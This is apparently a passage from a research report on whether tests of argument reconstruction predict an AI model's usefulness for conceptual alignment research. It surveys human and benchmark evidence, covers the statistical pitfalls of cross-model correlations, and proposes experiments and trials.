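Cullen and colleagues chose the LSAT questions partly because scores on them correlate well with academic achievement. This correlation is useful evidence about success in education, but a reconstruction test differs from research much as a law student's exam differs from a lawyer's work. In both the test and the exam, the examiner has already chosen the question, supplied the relevant facts and worked out an answer.

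### Choosing the argument with the better answer

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) uses a more direct measure of good judgement than grades. Teams of 5 to 21 people solved problems with known answers and explained their reasoning. Raters then read pairs of explanations and chose the better justified one. Raters who judge reasoning well should usually prefer the explanation behind the more accurate answer.

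The novices, 218 online workers, did so 62.2% of the time, and the six experts did so 74.4% of the time. All six experts had taught logic and had or were completing a postgraduate degree in logic or the psychology of reasoning. But they rated only nine of the 17 problems. On those nine, the experts did so 76% of the time and the novices 66%, a difference of about ten percentage points.

The difference varied between problems:

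| Problem | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Critiquing an argument | 87% | 96% |
| Identifying an object | 65% | 90% |
| Logical reasoning | 60% | 72% |
| Working out where and when someone took a photo | 60% | 65% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 98% | 93% |
| Updating a probability | 52% | 44% |

In the last problem, someone picks a person at random from two groups of 100, and the person has no flying licence. In group A, 20% of members have one, and in group B, 60% do. Teams had to work out how likely the person was to belong to group A. One team counted the people without a licence, 80 in A and 40 in B, and answered 80/120, or 67%. Another team set out Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, applied it line by line and got 25%.

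The second team's theorem and arithmetic were fine, but it calculated the answer for a person who *does* have a licence. A faithful reconstruction of its explanation would be orderly and largely correct, and a reader could easily miss the mistake without going back to the question. Few teams solved this problem, and the experts did no better than guessing across all the pairs of explanations for it.

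The raters may also have relied partly on superficial features such as length. On the nine shared problems, an explanation's word count correlated with the accuracy of its answer at 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the novices' preferences and 0.41 for the experts'. A rater who favoured longer explanations would therefore have done moderately well, and length could similarly help a model on Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated objections.

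The experts' ten-point advantage over the online workers reflects every difference between the two groups, so skill at reconstructing arguments can account for only part of it. The experts had taught argument analysis, but Marcoci and colleagues didn't test their skill at it separately. The experts probably also knew more mathematics, and they took longer over each choice, with a median of 14 seconds compared with 9.

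### How far the human results apply to models

The sizes of these correlations, such as the 0.34 among German undergraduates, aren't a reliable guide to what a study of models would find. Universities select their students, so few of them are very poor readers, and a narrow range of ability usually weakens correlations. A study of both tiny and frontier models would cover a much wider range and would probably find a stronger correlation, mostly because of general ability. A study of five frontier models would cover a narrower range than any class of students. Researchers can correct for differences in range, but only to some extent.

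People also acquire these skills together. A student who can pick out a warrant has usually spent years reading, writing essays and hearing other people disagree, which also trains judgement. Developers, however, can train a model on one skill alone. Ryu and colleagues used a few thousand examples to teach a small model to produce valid reconstructions 95% of the time. In a person, that level of skill would be a sign of long experience with arguments, but in the model it may only reflect training on those examples.

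Skills are not always more loosely connected in models than in people. Dai and colleagues tested eight models that differed greatly in general capability, and the models' ability to propose informative questions closely tracked that capability. Reconstruction scores are most likely to stop predicting other skills after developers train a model specifically for reconstruction. A correlation found in people is therefore a better guide to models whose developers ignored the test than to those whose developers tried to raise their scores.

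Unlike the students, a model may also be able to answer from memory. The 2019 paper by Münchow and colleagues prints all 30 arguments from the judgement test in German and English, with a table showing which are flawed, and a model may have read it during training. The students hadn't read it. A few may have come across the smoking studies in a lecture, but they would still have had to work out what was wrong with the arguments. Old tests of human reasoning would therefore need new texts before anyone used them to compare models.

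In humans, recognising an argument's structure and judging its quality are overlapping but separate skills, and this is the human result most likely to hold for models. The correlation between the two skills would stay well below 1 even after correcting for noisy tests. Claude Opus 4 made the same kind of mistake about Aunt Dahlia as a student who labels the biscuit argument correctly but misses its flaw.

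The failure of training to carry over is also still a warning, but whether reconstruction training improves a model's judgement has to be tested on models. The Princeton seminar adds little to such tests, because its students could discuss a puzzling diagram with an instructor, which is very different from training on finished reconstructions.

Findings about what makes a text difficult may transfer to models better than findings about the people tested, and they are easy to check. Students found warrants harder to identify than reasons, and did worse when an argument began with its reason instead of its claim. If models make the same mistakes on new texts, the test is probably difficult for them for similar reasons. If their mistakes depend on something else, such as how familiar the topic is, the same score means something different for a model than for a student.

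## Correlational and expert-comparison studies that could test the prediction

Münchow and colleagues could correlate structure with judgement because the same students took both tests. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of AI models, which would need a reconstruction score and a measure of conceptual research for each model. The closest data come from benchmarks built for other purposes.

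### What existing scores allow

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, turned 33 older datasets into 46 tasks and tested eleven models on them, from small open models to GPT-4.1. They grouped the tasks by skill, and three of the groups are relevant here:

- *Mining*: finding the parts of an argument in a text and deciding whether one part supports or attacks another.
- *Reasoning*: spotting fallacies and personal attacks, classifying patterns of reasoning, and choosing which of two premises is missing.
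- *Quality*: rating arguments or choosing the better of two.

Argument mining is only a rough proxy for reconstruction, because a model can do it without supplying anything the writer left out. Four other tasks require the model to supply a missing premise, but Ajjour and colleagues average the results with those from tasks such as writing counterarguments. They score all of these tasks by similarity to a reference answer.

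The table shows how the published averages correlate across models, with and without the two models that did best overall, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Prompt | Mining and reasoning, 11 models | Mining and reasoning, 9 models | Mining and quality, 11 models | Mining and quality, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| With four examples | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
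| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The link with reasoning is the most encouraging result for the proxy, since spotting a fallacy is a simple way of finding a flaw. The link weakens when models reason step by step, perhaps partly because of failures that have little to do with argument. For example, Qwen3-32B didn't finish its reasoning on 78% of the items in that group.

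The link with quality is much less secure. With the plainest prompt, removing two strong models that were good at both changes the correlation from 0.51 to −0.39. Neither figure is precise with so few models, but the positive correlation clearly depended on those two. Within model families, larger versions also improved more at mining than at judging quality.

Different measures of research ability rank different models first. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index but was close to chance on TASTE, which Claude Fable 5 led. The nine-point gap between them on TASTE is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. The index doesn't separate the two models cleanly either, because Cooper and colleagues substituted Opus 5's answer whenever Fable 5 refused a question. A reconstruction test that ranked Opus 5 first would therefore look valid by the index and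 useless by TASTE, but neither result would be much evidence of whether the test predicts research ability.

### Why a raw correlation proves little

Strong models tend to be good at most things. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that, among 19 models, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A factor here is one number per model that helps predict its scores on all the tests. When one factor accounts for so much of the variation, almost any two tests will correlate.

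Suppose a reconstruction test and a flaw-finding test correlate at 0.80 across models. Someone then gives the same models a broad set of unrelated tests as a measure of general ability, and finds that it correlates at 0.90 with reconstruction and 0.85 with flaw-finding. By the formula applied to the German students, the partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.15

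So general ability accounted for nearly all of the 0.80 correlation. This result is sensitive to the inputs, though. If the correlations with general ability were 0.85 and 0.80 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.38.

ArgBench has no separate measure of general ability, but its perspective tasks, such as deciding whether a claim is for or against a policy, can serve as a crude one. With the plainest prompt, holding perspective scores constant lowers the correlation between mining and reasoning from 0.92 to 0.74, and the correlation between mining and quality from 0.51 to 0.31. The 95% interval for the 0.31 is about −0.4 to 0.8.

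Comparing models of the same size might seem simpler. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. One factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and parameter count explained about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that this apparent general ability is best explained as a proxy for size.

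That conclusion seems too strong. More than half of the variation in the factor remains after accounting for size, and the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. The dominant factor did split into two large ones when Kearns assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, but it also split in a version that left size out. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ a lot in general ability, so a study should match models on a wide range of test scores rather than on size.

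Those scores need to be reliable, because controlling for a noisy measure of general ability removes too little of its effect. Suppose reconstruction and flaw-finding share only general ability, which correlates with them at 0.90 and 0.85. They will then correlate with each other at 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.77. If the measure of general ability has a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation will be about 0.40 when it should be zero.

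Noise in the two tests being compared has the opposite effect. By the earlier formula for noisy measures, a true correlation of 0.70 between a reconstruction test with a reliability of 0.5 and a research measure with a reliability of 0.6 will appear as

0.70 × √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.38

A researcher could therefore find 0.38 when the real link is strong, or when there is no link beyond general ability.

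There are also too few models. A correlation of 0.6 across 20 models has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, even if the models are independent. Models from the same company aren't independent, because they share training data and methods. If the 20 models come from five companies, and the scores of two models from the same company correlate at 0.7 on each test, the 20 models provide roughly as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval widens to about −0.2 to 0.9. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence would take about 86 independent models. Benchmark makers seldom do such calculations. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the articles they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

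A shared scoring method can also create a correlation. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted how closely their rankings agreed better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. If one AI judge scores both the reconstructions and the objections, models that write in a style it rates highly will do well on both, so people should score at least one of the two.

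In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) used 23 models from six families to examine whether four popular tests of common sense predict performance on eight tasks that require it. Some raw correlations were high, such as 0.88 between WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous words refer to, and a task about characters' false beliefs. But after controls for model size, family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation remained statistically significant. Some were still large, so the study may have had too few models to confirm them.

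They also fitted a formula to five of the families and used it to predict scores in the sixth. Adding the commonsense scores greatly improved the predictions for false beliefs and for a task about physical events, but predictions for sarcasm remained worse than guessing the average. Cleaned-up versions of the commonsense tests predicted no better than the originals, so a fairer way to score reconstructions wouldn't necessarily make the scores more predictive. A commonsense test's top three models and a task's top three typically had about one model in common, which is the most discouraging result for someone choosing a model.

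Some proxies pass this kind of check. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examines how well substitute benchmarks predict scores on tests written in a model user's own language. Several substitute-target pairs stayed strongly correlated after controls for model size and reading comprehension, although a test of facts about Sweden did not. When the analysis left out each of 17 model families in turn, two of the positive results proved to depend on which models it included. A cross-model study of reconstruction should run the same checks, but the designs below can avoid much of the problem.

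### Reconstructing and criticising the same texts

Researchers can get far more data by comparing texts within each model. They could take 120 short arguments about alignment and related questions, each with a crux that several experts agree is flawed. The crux would be implicit in half the texts. The LMCA dataset could supply some of the arguments, since its first version has 279 positions with at least two rated objections. Epoch AI notes that the dataset isn't public, which makes it less likely that models saw the answers in training.

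Each of eight models would reconstruct every text's argument in one conversation and write its best objection in another, so that the reconstruction couldn't help with the objection. One group of graders would score the reconstructions, recording separately whether each included the flawed premise. Another group, without seeing the reconstructions, would decide whether each objection identified the premise agreed to be flawed and gave a good reason to doubt it. At the 5 to 15 minutes each that LMCA's raters needed, grading 960 objections would take one person 80 to 240 hours, though checking for an agreed flaw should be quicker.

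A study could test whether a model finds the flaw more often in the texts it reconstructs well. General ability couldn't explain that pattern, because the model is the same throughout, but text difficulty could, because a confusing text makes both tasks harder. The analysis therefore also has to compare models on the same texts. Suppose model A reconstructs the first text better than model B does, and B reconstructs the second text better. If reconstruction matters, A should be more likely to find the flaw in the first text, and B in the second. Differences in the models' general ability or the texts' difficulty wouldn't produce that reversal.

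It would count against the proxy if, after these adjustments, models found the flaw in, say, 52% of the texts they reconstructed well and 50% of those they reconstructed badly. With 960 objections split evenly, the margin of error on that two-point gap is about six points, or somewhat more because answers about the same text aren't independent, so a ten-point benefit would be unlikely. It would also be a bad sign if the link were no stronger for implicit cruxes than for stated ones, since reconstruction differs from ordinary reading in supplying implicit premises.

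Noise would lower the measured correlation here too. The estimated ceiling of 85 on LMCA implies that the experts' ratings have a reliability of 0.85² ≈ 0.72. If a single reconstruction has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as about 0.42. Having each model attempt both tasks several times would reduce the noise.

Drucker and Mahowald's game of definitions and counterexamples could provide a second measure of flaw-finding. Its texts are much shorter, so people could judge more of them, but trained people disagree about which counterexamples are good.

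### Giving models an expert's reconstruction

If poor reconstruction is what stops a model from finding flaws, handing it a good reconstruction should help. For this experiment, experts would write reconstructions of about 175 arguments before anyone told them where the flaws were, so that they couldn't emphasise the flawed premise. Each model would then write an objection to each argument under four conditions:

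- with the text alone
- with the text and an instruction to check every step
- with the text and a paraphrase as long as the expert's reconstruction
- with the text and the expert's reconstruction

People who don't know the condition would judge whether each objection finds the flaw, applying the same standard throughout, unlike in *ReviewScore*.

The important comparison is between the reconstruction and the paraphrase. Suppose a model finds 40% of flaws with the text alone, 45% with the paraphrase and 60% with the reconstruction. Then five points of the improvement come from reading the argument twice and 15 from having the premises set out. About 175 texts per condition would be enough to reliably detect the 15-point difference, and fewer might be enough because every condition uses the same texts.

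If the expert's reconstruction produced no gain over the paraphrase, that would be strong evidence against the proxy, because this experiment gives reconstruction every advantage. The expert's list even states the flawed premise when the argument leaves it implicit. For the same reason, a gain would be weaker evidence for the proxy. Equal gains for good and bad reconstructors would also count against the proxy. A model that already reconstructs well should gain little from an expert's version, so equal gains would suggest that the reconstruction test measures something else.

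If a model misses 60% of flaws with the text alone and still misses 40% with a perfect reconstruction, better reconstruction could remove at most a third of its failures. Removing the rest would require judging the premises better, as with the Aunt Dahlia argument.

### Testing experts and novices

A reconstruction test should be able to identify people who are good at conceptual research. Researchers could recruit 40 people with a record of such work and 40 graduates from other fields, and give them all the same tests of reconstruction, flaw-finding and verbal reasoning, plus a short test of alignment knowledge. Everyone would also spend a day writing an answer to the same open research question, and the experts would submit an unpublished piece of research.

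Judges would rate the writing without seeing the writers' names or test scores. Baig and colleagues' procedure for TASTE, in which judges hold discussions in pairs before giving final ratings, is a good model. It took about 90 hours of researchers' time, including an hour of discussion for every 15 proposals, and research essays would take longer to read. Baig and colleagues also recommend giving judges work in their own narrower areas of expertise, to reduce disagreements about the facts.

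Experts would probably beat novices on almost any difficult reading test, so higher reconstruction scores among experts would by themselves be weak evidence for the prediction. Comparing experts and novices with similar verbal scores would be more informative. The best evidence would come from testing whether, among experts with equal verbal ability and experience, those who reconstruct arguments better also produce better-rated research.

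Experts also differ less from one another than people in general do. If their reconstruction scores have half the usual spread, a correlation of 0.50 in a broad population would shrink to about 0.28 among experts, and 40 experts are too few to distinguish 0.28 from zero. A null result among experts would therefore be inconclusive without more participants. There would be serious doubt about the proxy, however, if experts reconstructed arguments no better than novices with the same verbal scores but were clearly better at finding flaws and wrote much better answers. That result would suggest that the test doesn't measure what makes experts good at research.

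A positive result would show that the test measures something useful in people, but this study can't replace the tests on models, because models may answer from memory.

### A trial with matched models

One model is more useful than another if researchers do better work with it. A trial could measure this with pairs of models that score nearly the same on mathematics, coding, knowledge and reading comprehension but clearly differ on reconstruction. Such pairs may be hard to find among frontier models, because Kierans and colleagues found that these models recover premises about equally well. A team could create more pairs by training one copy of a model on arguments with their reconstructions and another copy on the same arguments alone. These trained pairs would show whether teaching reconstruction makes a model more useful, while naturally occurring pairs would show whether buyers can rely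 on the score.

Each researcher would do six half-day tasks, three with each model in a pair, in random order and without knowing which model was which. In two tasks the researcher could criticise a draft argument, in two find the crux between opposing positions, and in two propose a new approach to a problem. Experts would rate the finished work blind. The team would also record the time spent and ask which points the researcher already knew. Researchers' own estimates of how much the model helped would be a secondary measure, given METR's doubts about such estimates.

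Comparing each researcher's average work quality with the better reconstructor to their average with the worse one controls for differences in talent. If the mean improvement is half the standard deviation of these differences across researchers, about 32 researchers would be enough to detect it. Detecting an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 200.

However many researchers take part, the result of a trial with only one pair of models could be due to some other difference between the two, such as how concisely they write. It would be better to divide the researchers among several pairs. With six pairs, the chance that the better reconstructor would win in all six by luck is 1 in 64. The result for each pair would be less certain, but the overall answer would be more general.

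The trial also needs a comparison that should produce a difference, such as one between a frontier model and a much weaker one. If researchers did no better with the frontier model, the tasks or ratings would be too insensitive to show anything. If they did much better with the frontier model but equally well with both models in the matched pairs, that would be the most direct evidence against the proxy. If the models that reconstruct arguments better were more useful only for criticism, that would support a narrower use of the test, since good reconstruction may help researchers work with existing arguments without helping them produce new ideas.

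### Whether the proxy would survive training

If the proxy passed all these tests, developers would have a reason to train on it, which could break the relationship that made it useful. Suppose a score is the sum of skill, which also makes a model useful, and test-specific habits, such as listing about as many premises as the grader expects. If skill has a variance of 4 across models and habits have a variance of 1, the score correlates with skill at √(4/5) ≈ 0.89. If some developers then train on the test and the variance of the habits grows to 12, the correlation falls to √(4/16) = 0.50, even though no model has become less skilled.

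Training could also improve skill, as it did in Ryu and colleagues' experiments, but it may raise reconstruction scores much more than it raises skill. Their trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base produced valid reconstructions far more often than an ordinary Qwen3-8B, yet training raised its average on the seven tests by only 2.4 points. A model with such a large lead in validity without this training would probably be much stronger overall.

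ArgBench provides less favourable evidence. Ajjour and colleagues trained Mistral-22B on argument mining and then on one of five target tasks, and compared this with training on the target task alone.

| Target task | Target task only | Mining first |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a text into argument parts | 0.270 | 0.194 |
| Judging how similar two arguments are | 0.636 | 0.479 |
| Rating an argument's quality | 0.554 | 0.552 |
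| Spotting personal attacks | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Writing counterarguments | 0.825 | 0.803 |

Training on mining first never helped. It even lowered the score on the first task, which is itself a form of mining, so the two-stage procedure probably caused some of the harm. Ajjour and colleagues emphasise that mining was better preparation than the other skills for rating arguments and writing counterarguments, but the differences were tiny.

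People preferred directly trained models too. On a five-point scale, they rated how well Mistral-22B's counterarguments opposed the original argument. The average was 3.49 when the model was trained to write counterarguments and 2.81 when it was trained on the other tasks instead. A developer who wants better objections may therefore do best to train on objections and keep reconstruction as a test. But this requires examples of good objections, which are hard to obtain in conceptual alignment research.

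Keeping the test texts secret would prevent memorisation, but models could still learn habits that work on any text with the same scoring rule. Developers could make this harder by regularly changing the scoring method as well as the texts, and by checking progress with a measure they don't train on, which is how Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE. But current models score so close to chance on TASTE that it couldn't yet detect a modest improvement or decline.

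The direct test is to train some models on argument reconstruction and see whether their scores still predict how many flaws they find. Suppose that, among models not trained on reconstruction, those scoring 60 find 40% of flaws and those scoring 80 find 60%. A team then trains a model from 60 to 80. If it now finds about 60% of flaws, the relationship has held. If it finds only 44%, the model has made a fifth of the expected gain, and a score of 80 predicts less flaw-finding in a trained model than in an untrained one. The scores could still help someone choose among untrained models, but only if they know which models are untrained, and developers don't usually publish everything they train on.
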